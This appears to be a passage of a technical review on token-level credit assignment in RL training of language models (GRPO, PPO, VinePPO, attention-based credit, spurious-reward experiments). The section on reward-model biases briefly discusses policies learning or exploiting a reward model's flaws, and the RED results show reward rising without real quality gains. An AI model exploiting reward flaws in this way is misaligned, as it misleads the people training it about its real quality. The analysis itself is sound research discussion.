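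Besides removing noise, STAPO's mask trains the model away from unlikely tokens at confident positions, whether or not they do any harm. It deletes the push for such a token in right answers but keeps the push against it in wrong ones. If half the answers to a prompt succeed and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, the average push on a neutral token's logit becomes $-0.25\,p(1-p)$, the same as if writing the token lowered the reward by 0.25.

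Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the masked tokens contributed to the answers. The most frequently masked were digits, dollar signs, and words such as "Wait", "But" and "Since", and an unexpected "Wait" may well start a useful correction. When they masked every unlikely token, whatever the policy's confidence at that position, scores fell below those of the best existing method. Raising the probability limit for masking from 0.002 to 0.2 cut the smallest model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 17.4% to 7.2%.

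### Mistakes that share in the reward

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in text that GRPO was rewarding. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the mistaken passages in positive-advantage rollouts from the first 50 updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. These passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint.

So errors remained after 50 updates. The counts come without the total number of tokens, so they don't show whether errors became rarer as a share of the text, and the passages at different checkpoints may contain different kinds of mistakes. Sampling from an imperfect policy would also keep producing errors if training neither reinforced nor removed them.

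One rewarded answer from a 4-billion-parameter model began by restating a geometry problem as a table. It then drifted into broken formulas, a Korean phrase, the word "Daisy" and "You're absolutely right" before starting again and solving the problem. It was the only correct answer in its group of eight, so GRPO gave it an advantage of $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$. Every token of the digression got that multiplier, and the group had no other correct answer to compare it with.

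Lou and colleagues' remedy, tail-aware credit calibration (TACO), reduces the positive credit of tokens that are surprising given how confident the policy was. It flags a token of probability $p$ when

$$p<\alpha\,e^{-H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Where the policy is almost certain, the threshold is just under 1%. Where it is spread evenly over seven options, the threshold is about 0.14%. A flagged token keeps at least a tenth of its credit, and more if it is close to the threshold. The method flagged 1.9% of the tokens in positively rewarded answers on average. Like STAPO, it leaves negative credit alone, so it also pushes against unlikely tokens regardless of their effect.

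On eight mathematics and science benchmarks, TACO raised the average score by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO on four models, with three runs of each. The choice of tokens seems to matter, because on the smallest model TACO scored 31.7% and GRPO 28.6%, while reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave 27.0%. Setting the credit of the flagged tokens to zero gave 29.1%, which supports the view that some unlikely tokens are worth learning. When two models were trained for twice the usual length, GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off and then declined, while TACO's kept improving.

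The same experiments provide an independent test of STAPO, which beat GRPO by only 0.7 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. STAPO's own paper reported a difference of 5.7 points under the same restricted sampling. The two papers used different training lengths and GRPO settings, so the benefit of masking spurious tokens probably depends a good deal on the rest of the training setup.

### Which choices training changes

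At most positions in a long solution, the policy has little choice of next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million positions in answers from Qwen3-8B. At about half of them it was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The uncertain positions were typically filled by words like "however", "thus" and "suppose", and the certain ones by word endings and fragments of code.

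They then trained models using the gradient from only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each batch. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were higher than with training on all tokens, rising from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only half a point. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. This fits the gradient formula, in which the logit of a nearly certain token hardly changes, whatever the advantage.

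Researchers disagree about what this implies. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) argues that standard GRPO emphasizes the wrong tokens. In its data, the policy predicts brackets, operators and variable names with near certainty, and one error in them can ruin a solution. The unlikely tokens that get larger gradients are mostly replaceable words such as "output" or "location". But the policy has little left to learn from a bracket it already gets right. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) formalizes this point with a bound under which only positions with enough entropy can carry much credit.

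The policy may be uncertain about a token because the choice makes no difference, as between "thus" and "so". A verbal tic that appears 40% of the time is at a high-entropy position by Wang and colleagues' threshold, so training only on such positions would keep all of its noise. Cheng and colleagues' value gap was largest when they selected the most uncertain 40% of tokens and smaller when they selected only the most uncertain of those, which suggests that some of the most uncertain choices matter less.

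In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the original model. They computed the next-token probabilities of the trained and original models at every position in the trained model's answers. The two distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

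The changed positions account for most of the improvement. The original model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's level, when an average of 38 tokens in its answers came from the SimpleRL version, at positions where the two models disagreed strongly. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed the gain. The swaps show that the 38 tokens matter as a set, but some of them could be changes of style that came along with the useful ones.

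Sparse change limits how much uniform credit can have disturbed, but it doesn't rule out altered habits. Meng and colleagues counted a position as strongly changed if its divergence (a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69) exceeded 0.1. If the probability of a verbal habit rises from 20% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.09, so it would not be counted. The average change was also largest at the beginning of an answer and rose again slightly at the end, where greetings, restatements and sign-offs appear.

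### Following a habit through a run

Meng and colleagues also tracked how a 7-billion-parameter model changed during training. At each checkpoint, they recomputed token probabilities on a fixed set of texts written by the final model. Divergence from the original model grew steadily, and fastest at the positions that had changed most. The set of strongly changed positions came to resemble the final set only near the end of training. This could mean that some early changes reversed or that most of the final ones came late, but the overlap between the sets can't distinguish the two.

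The same method would work for a single side behaviour, such as opening with "Great question!". These studies instead measured single updates, compared models before and after training, or reported benchmark scores, so they give little direct evidence on whether a habit strengthened by training later fades.

Nearly all of these studies also trained models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, so they can't show what happens to a habit when a reward model scores it directly.

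## Experiments that assign credit more finely

In one of the main comparisons on human preferences, Ahmadian and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO. They treated each response as a single action, which gives all its tokens equal credit, while PPO uses a critic meant to distinguish the useful parts of an answer from the rest. If equal credit did serious harm, PPO should have performed better.

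### REINFORCE against PPO

They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with reference texts on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. Vanilla policy gradient, the middle row, subtracts a critic's prediction at each token but otherwise uses the real reward.

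| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, one running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The paper reports a lead over PPO of 3.2 to 20.3 points, but the upper figure is for vanilla policy gradient. Whole-response REINFORCE leads PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points in three comparisons.

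Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance is a small problem in a well-trained language model. They also found that PPO's clipping, which limits large updates, affected less than 5% of the loss, and that training went slightly better without it. Since the reward covers only complete answers, they see no need to model partial ones.

The second reason is weaker than it seems. With one reward at the end, the gradient formula is the same whether the response counts as one action or as many, as Jang's note showed. REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient differ mainly in their baselines, and their win rates are only 0.3 to 3 points apart, which may be chance because each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The large gap is between vanilla policy gradient and PPO, which lets the critic's predictions replace part of the reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a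 critic that much, but weak evidence about whether accurate token credit would help.

The set-up may also partly explain PPO's poor results. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions. The average reward was 1.46 with PPO and −0.08 with RLOO, but GPT-4 rated the two about equally.

### Testing the critic

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) suggest in *VinePPO* that simple methods perform about as well as PPO because PPO's critic predicts poorly. This is easy to check with a language model, because the policy can write many continuations of any partial solution, and the share that succeed estimates what the critic should have predicted.

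On mathematics problems, the critics made biased predictions and barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Most steps didn't change the probability of solving the problem. In one example, only the second step mattered, and after it the model always finished correctly.

This supports the guess that a critic would be poor at identifying text that didn't matter, at least when trained in the usual way on multi-step mathematics. It may not hold for RLHF, where answers are often shorter and the score depends on style as well as substance. Zhang writes in a survey of credit assignment that the quality of critics in RLHF "remains debated".

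VinePPO replaces the critic with extra continuations sampled from the policy. It splits an answer into reasoning steps, samples $K$ continuations from the start of each step, and averages their rewards. The credit for a step is the average just after it minus the average just before it, and every token in the step gets that same credit. VinePPO doesn't train the policy on the continuations themselves.

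Suppose an answer has an even chance of success both before and after an irrelevant remark. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.5 gives the remark +0.5 or −0.5. VinePPO gives it credit with an average of zero and a standard deviation of

$$0.5\sqrt{2/K}$$

which is 0.71 for one continuation at each point, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for eight. With a single continuation, then, the finer method is noisier than uniform credit. The case is different when the outcome is already settled: all the continuations then agree, and the remark gets exactly zero.

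Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K). They sampled 64 answers per training question for every method and tuned PPO extensively. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its iterations generally took longer, but it passed the other methods' best accuracy up to three times faster in total time.

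However many continuations VinePPO samples, its average update follows the gradient of expected reward, as REINFORCE's does. Its gains over RLOO are therefore evidence that noise in uniform credit slows learning, but not that uniform credit systematically rewards useless text.

VinePPO also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. One possible explanation is that noisy credit reinforces incidental text in answers that were correct by luck, which helps the model reproduce those answers but doesn't help with new problems. If so, the incidental text is a side behaviour that does measurable harm, but accuracy alone can't confirm that.

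### Returning to an earlier point in an answer

Continuations can also measure the effect of one phrase, as in Cheng and colleagues' test of forced tokens. Zhang proves that comparing the phrase with a stated alternative is unbiased if both start from the same restored state and continue in the same way. The measured effect depends on the alternative, so "Great question!" may have no effect compared with another greeting but some effect compared with no greeting.

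Without restoring the state or making strong assumptions, researchers may be unable to tell from logs even whether an action's effect is positive or negative. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded reward is 1. The record is the same whether the first action raises the expected reward by a half compared with the second or lowers it by a half, because nobody saw what the other action would have earned.

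For a model that only writes text, the prefix contains nearly everything needed to restart generation from that point. Zhang points out that feeding the text back in still doesn't restore the exact state of the software, and cites a result by Matteson (2026) that this mismatch can add noise to estimates of token credit. He recommends branching repeatedly from what should be the same state to see how much the results vary. Restarting an agent that edits files or browses the web also requires restoring its environment, which can be much harder.

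The method takes a lot of computation for long answers. With ten equal steps and eight continuations from the start of each, the policy generates about 44 times as many tokens as are in the answer it trains on. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME. At that length, the continuations for one answer would total about a million tokens.

### Dividing the score by attention

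Other methods try to get token credit from the reward model, which already processes the whole answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. Its method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the last layer's weights at the point where the reward model computes the score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to add up to one over the answer. It then divides the score in proportion to these weights, so a token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the score.

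They compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a control that split the score equally among the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

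On dialogue, giving each token an equal share of the reward produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point improvement, although equal shares contain no information about which tokens mattered. In the film-review task, ordinary PPO became unstable as answers got longer, while training with equal shares stayed stable.

A likely reason is the way PPO passes the reward back to earlier tokens. A setting called λ controls how much it relies on the actual reward rather than on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0.95, a common value, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so almost all the information about the reward in that advantage comes through the critic. Spreading the score along the answer avoids the problem of a weak critic, even if the shares don't show which tokens mattered. REINFORCE doesn't have this problem, so much of the benefit may not carry over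 to it.

The attention shares did matter for film reviews, where ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. An automated judge also preferred ABC's dialogue model to the ordinary one 69% of the time. But when Li and colleagues tried ABC on question answering, its average reward was −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO. They suggest that attention doesn't capture what affects the score.

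ABC can also give systematic credit to text that has no effect. Suppose an answer scores 2 with or without a tic halfway through. Without the tic, the first half of the answer gets 50% of the attention. The tic draws attention to itself and reduces that share to 40%. PPO credits a token with the rewards from that point on, which come to 1.0 without the tic and 1.2 with it. Training therefore makes the tic more common, although the score never changed. (If the answer scored −2, the tic would become less common.)

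Chan and colleagues prove that ABC leaves the best possible policy unchanged, but the proof assumes that the finished answer's score and attention are already fixed at each prefix. When the policy samples, both depend on tokens it hasn't written yet, which is how credit can shift from earlier text to the tic.

### Dividing the score by differences

RED, a method from Li and colleagues, instead uses the reward model's score after every token. Each token's reward is the change it makes to this running score. In their example, a model answers whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the opening "Yes" gets the most credit.

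This looks as though it would reward a greeting for a momentary rise in the score. But if the algorithm adds up all the rewards from token $t$ onwards, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\tilde r_k=R(x,y)-R(x,h_t)$$

The first term is the final score and the second is the running score before token $t$. The second term depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. If a greeting raises the running score by 0.5 but makes no difference to the final score, the rewards on later tokens total 0.5 less and cancel the gain. PPO with λ below 1 gives less weight to later rewards, so they cancel the gain only partly.

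Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward, about as large as the normal variation between tokens, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. PPO still did better than with a single reward at the end. The same algebra shows that noise on earlier tokens acts as a random baseline for later ones, which makes the updates more variable but doesn't bias them.

RED raised the reward on question answering for all three models tested with PPO. The table also shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4.

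| Model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

For the two newer models, reward rose without a clear gain in GPT-4's judgement. On summaries, the margin grew substantially for two models and shrank slightly for LLaMA3. RED raised LLaMA-7B's reward on question answering by 2.02 with PPO but only 0.33 with RLOO, which has no critic. I'd expect this if much of the benefit comes from reducing PPO's reliance on its critic.

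*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) objects that reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for partial ones may be inaccurate. The alternative it describes, SCAR, uses Shapley values, which credit each part of an answer with its average contribution across different combinations of the other parts. Measuring those contributions normally means scoring answers with pieces missing, and those scores may be inaccurate too.

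### Biases in the reward model

None of these ways of dividing a score can detect a wrong score. If the reward model prefers a greeting, finer credit only makes the policy learn the greeting more reliably. ABC does this when the greeting gets much of the reward model's attention, and therefore much of the credit. RED does this because the running score rises at the greeting and stays higher.

Attention weights can't be negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the answer's score. If a good answer contains a false sentence that attracts the reward model's attention, ABC can reward that sentence more than it would if the score were split equally across tokens. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also warn that better optimization could make a policy exploit the reward model's flaws more, though they found no increase over ordinary RLHF in their experiments.

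### Sentences before tokens

Chen and colleagues argue that tokens are too small a unit for human preferences, which usually concern whole claims or the tone of a passage. Their method, S2T-RLHF, first divides credit among sentences. It deletes up to three different words from each sentence, one at a time, and measures how the reward model's score changes. A bargaining formula turns these changes into a share for each sentence, and a small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. Finally, the method multiplies the answer's advantage by a bounded positive weight for each token.

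The S2T-RLHF experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won 53.0% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%, with the rest tied. It won 51.5% and lost 38.0% against ABC, and won 48.1% and lost 43.1% against SCAR. On other datasets, with a reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF every time but lost to ABC on two toxicity tests and to SCAR on a test of harmful requests.

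A cruder division of credit did nearly as well as the full method, as in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment. S2T-RLHF still beat ordinary RLHF by 51.4% to 38.8% when it gave every sentence an equal share and kept only the division within sentences.

At a high learning rate, the training reward under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF's did not. Chen and colleagues present this as an illustrative run, so it shows that token-level credit can fail this way, but not how often.

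The positive weights have a drawback for neutral habits. In the earlier tic example, suppose the tic gets a weight of 1.5 and the alternative gets a weight of 1. After a right choice, where the advantage is +0.5, the tic's logit rises by 0.04 on average instead of staying level, and after a wrong choice it falls by 0.04. The policy learns to say "basically" more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, although the word doesn't affect whether it is right. This effect is systematic, like that of GRPO's division by length, so more rollouts won't remove it.

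### How large the gains are and what they cost

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose a way of assigning credit. It doesn't rank the methods, because the papers' results aren't comparable enough. The reversals above support this, since ABC did better than ordinary PPO in one group's experiments and worse in another's.

The costs are easier to compare, because Chen and colleagues timed four methods on the same hardware.

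| Method | Seconds per training step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF with PPO | 11.67 | |
| ABC | 13.24 | 13.5% |
| S2T-RLHF | 21.18 | 81.5% |
| SCAR | 26.98 | 131.2% |

These comparisons gave each method the same number of training steps, not the same computing time. Ordinary RLHF could have run about 80% more steps in the time S2T-RLHF took, which might have removed some of the difference in quality. VinePPO's result is stronger in this respect because VinePPO was ahead when the methods were compared by elapsed time.

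Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, and expects it to cause more trouble with agents. In one software-repair setup, an agent averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per task. If an early wrong command ruins the result, dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty. Most of these experiments use short dialogues and summaries, which are therefore an easy case for equal credit.

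### Measurements of side behaviour

These studies evaluated finer credit assignment mainly by reward, accuracy or an automated judge's preferences. None of the results above shows how a particular neutral habit, such as a greeting, changed during training.

Some of the secondary measurements come closer to measuring side behaviours. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiment with Llama, answers averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO, 39.1 after vanilla policy gradient and 47.2 after REINFORCE. So the choice of algorithm can change answer length a great deal, even with the same reward model. But length isn't necessarily neutral with respect to reward, since the reward model may have preferred some lengths to others.

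Li and colleagues also trained a LLaMA model on a reward that combined helpfulness with a penalty for harm. With RLOO, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but reduced the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%. With PPO and the same reward, it raised the share of safe answers from 50% to 55%. Because the reward penalized harm, the drop in safe answers under RLOO is a conflict between two goals rather than a leftover habit.

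In Chen and colleagues' runs, finer credit (S2T-RLHF) moved the policy further from its starting model than ordinary RLHF did, with average KL divergences of 0.0084 and 0.0052 late in training. These figures include both useful and stray changes. To separate them, an experimenter could start with a model that has a known neutral habit and compare how often the habit appears across random seeds under uniform and finer credit. Less variation between seeds under finer credit would suggest less noise, while a shift in the same direction across seeds would suggest a bias.

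## Experiments with random and misleading rewards

If a coin flip decides each answer's reward, no habit earns more reward than another on average, and the expected policy gradient is zero. If a habit still becomes more common in nearly every such run, the training algorithm itself must be causing the increase.

### Constant rewards in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-to-English model with REINFORCE, using a reward based on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The model's test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

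They suspected that training had improved the score by making likely tokens more likely, which they call the peakiness effect. With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, sampling a token of probability 0.9 raises its logit by 0.1, and sampling any other token lowers it by 0.9. These changes average zero over many samples, but nine updates in ten make the likely token more likely. In a simulation with a vocabulary of about 30,700 tokens, a single update with a constant reward usually raised the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens.

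Subtracting a constant baseline that made the expected reward zero stopped the translation model from learning. This must happen when the reward is constant, because every advantage is then zero, so a constant reward can't sharpen a policy under RLOO or GRPO either.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) found that constant rewards raised BLEU by an average of only 0.09. They also adapted a model to a kind of text it had not trained on, where there was more to learn. Using BLEU as the reward raised the model's score from 20.35 to 22.62, or to 24.53 with a running-average baseline, while a constant reward left the score unchanged.

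The constant reward still made that model's output more predictable. The average probability of its most likely token rose by 115%, compared with 89% under plain BLEU rewards. So sharpening the distribution doesn't explain the better translations, and it can happen even when the reward carries no information. A greeting that the policy already writes 90% of the time could become more common in this way.

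### Coin-flip rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual answer check with less and less informative rewards. The model scored 49.4% before training on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | the correct answer | 29.1 |
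| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | the untrained model's most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the right answer, so reaching them takes mostly sound reasoning, and that a response can match a label only if it states a readable answer. Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no such information. Even if most of the rewarded answers were correct, that wouldn't be enough to explain the effect of random rewards, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so penalizes the unrewarded answers, most of which would also be correct.

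The behaviour that grew was what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program in the middle of its solution and then writes the program's output itself, because it cannot run code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose gradually to 95.6%. With the other uninformative rewards, it reached about 90% within 15 steps.

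True rewards also made code more common at first, but its use declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. After 150 steps, 237 of the 500 test answers contained code, down from 325 before training, whereas with random rewards the number had risen to 410. This is a rare recorded case of a habit that grew early in training and later faded. It faded under a reward that could favour solving problems in words once that worked better, which a random reward can't do.

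Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the gains. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. When they gave the format reward only to answers without code, the gain from that reward disappeared. When they restricted the incorrect reward in the same way, the gain on MATH-500 remained, so other habits must also have helped. They mention less repetition as one possibility.

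Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. These models had different habits to amplify. Most of them never wrote code, while one version of OLMo wrote it in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. Forcing Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to start its answers with Python cut its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Accuracy therefore rises only if the amplified habit helps, so a test on one model can't show how amplification would affect another.

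### How clipping can favour likely tokens

The mechanism that Shao and colleagues propose arises when training reuses rollouts after the policy has changed. PPO and GRPO track the change for each token with the ratio

$$r=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

and maximize

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2 and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer affects it. Once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, a negative advantage no longer affects it. Updates that would move the probability back still count in full.

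Suppose the policy used a habit 10% of the time when it wrote the rollouts, and random rewards give advantages of +1 and −1 equally often. If earlier updates have by chance raised the rate to 13%, clipping discards the rewards for the habit and keeps the penalties. The average push on its logit is then

$$-\tfrac12\times0.13\times0.87\approx-0.057$$

If the rate has instead fallen to 7%, clipping discards the penalties and keeps the rewards, and the average push is $\tfrac12\times0.07\times0.93\approx+0.033$. Clipping pushes the rate back in both cases, but more strongly after a rise than after an equal fall. Over many batches, this makes the rarer option even rarer.

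Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe the asymmetry in terms of absolute changes. The upper limit lets a token's probability rise by at most $\varepsilon$ times its old value. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points before clipping affects it, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. The upper limit never affects a token at 90%, because raising its probability by a fifth would take it above 100%.

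Clipping has no effect, even when enabled, if the software makes only one update per batch of rollouts, because the old and new policies are identical at that update and every ratio is exactly 1. Two experiments that both use "GRPO with clipping at 0.2" can therefore differ in whether this bias is present.

Shao and colleagues used this fact to test their explanation. In one setup they switched clipping off, and in two others they changed batch sizes so that each batch got a single update, which also removed clipping. Random rewards increased both code reasoning and accuracy with clipping, but none of the runs without it showed the same rise over 650 steps. When they repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, however, results varied widely, and some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but present clipping bias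 as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

### The dispute over clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to check which algorithms follow the true policy gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that approximates the natural gradient. Accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with true rewards. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards could raise or lower accuracy a great deal. GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another.

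Oertell and colleagues also tested GRPO and plain REINFORCE on a bandit with two equally good options. GRPO tended towards whichever option the policy initially preferred, but REINFORCE did not. This is the clearest evidence that the algorithm itself is biased, because a bandit has no memorized answers or prompt templates that could produce the result. The researchers attribute the bias to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. Clipping is the likelier cause, because dividing by the standard deviation can't favour either option if the rewards are independent of the choice.

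Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the gains in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times, using the same settings as Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of the earlier results. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in these runs.

They also derive a bound implying that, at these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, but the bound doesn't establish this. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has a random sign and mostly cancels over many rollouts, whereas a systematic correction adds up. A systematic correction one-seventeenth the size of the unclipped part would match what remains of it after about 300 rollouts, and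 each batch in a run like this holds far more. The bound covers only the correction's average size, not whether it is systematic, so it leaves open whether clipping provides a learning signal.

Their entropy measurements support part of the original mechanism. Under random rewards, the policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping therefore made the policy concentrate on fewer outputs, though this didn't reliably raise accuracy. For side behaviours, the change in entropy matters more than the change in accuracy, because a policy that concentrates on its most likely outputs will usually show its common habits more often.

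To explain why some models improve, Chen and colleagues look at how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss compared with true rewards is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The paper argues that stronger models therefore lose less and are more likely to benefit. But the loss is also 1.75 if only two answers are correct, so the formula doesn't favour strong models over very weak ones. Nor does a small loss explain a gain, because the loss is measured against training with true rewards. Coin-flip rewards give correct answers zero expected credit, the same as no training.

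Some of their experiments fit the prediction about stronger models. A Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, though its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen-Math model gained much less. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

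### Memorized problems and low starting scores

The gains may also be due more to the test than to the training, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen much of MATH-500 before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered only 2% correctly.

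They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. They conclude that contamination of the test data is the main reason spurious rewards appeared to work.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorization and looks for the network layers that produce it. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model can also start answering a question correctly because it has learned to format its answer.

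The model's starting score was probably too low as well. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already had without the template before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that RL should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the group behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on coin flips.

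Both objections concern accuracy. A low starting score can make a small change in habits look like a large gain in ability, and memorized answers can make the gain even larger. Neither objection explains why the share of the policy's answers containing Python rose from 65% to 95.6%, because the researchers measured this by searching for the word "python", whether or not the answers were correct.

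### Random rewards as a probe

Contamination can't account for every gain, because some OLMo models in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) improved under random rewards on freshly generated word problems. Mao and colleagues propose using such training to probe what a model could learn to do, since the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

One experiment used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more selected data had begun. Answers were collected from each version and given random rewards, and each version was then trained on each set of answers. The table gives accuracy in percent over 16 runs of each combination of version and answer set.

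| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Both versions received identical answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't explain why the later version changed more. This is evidence that Chen and colleagues' account is incomplete. The same random updates can have very different effects depending on what the network has already learned.

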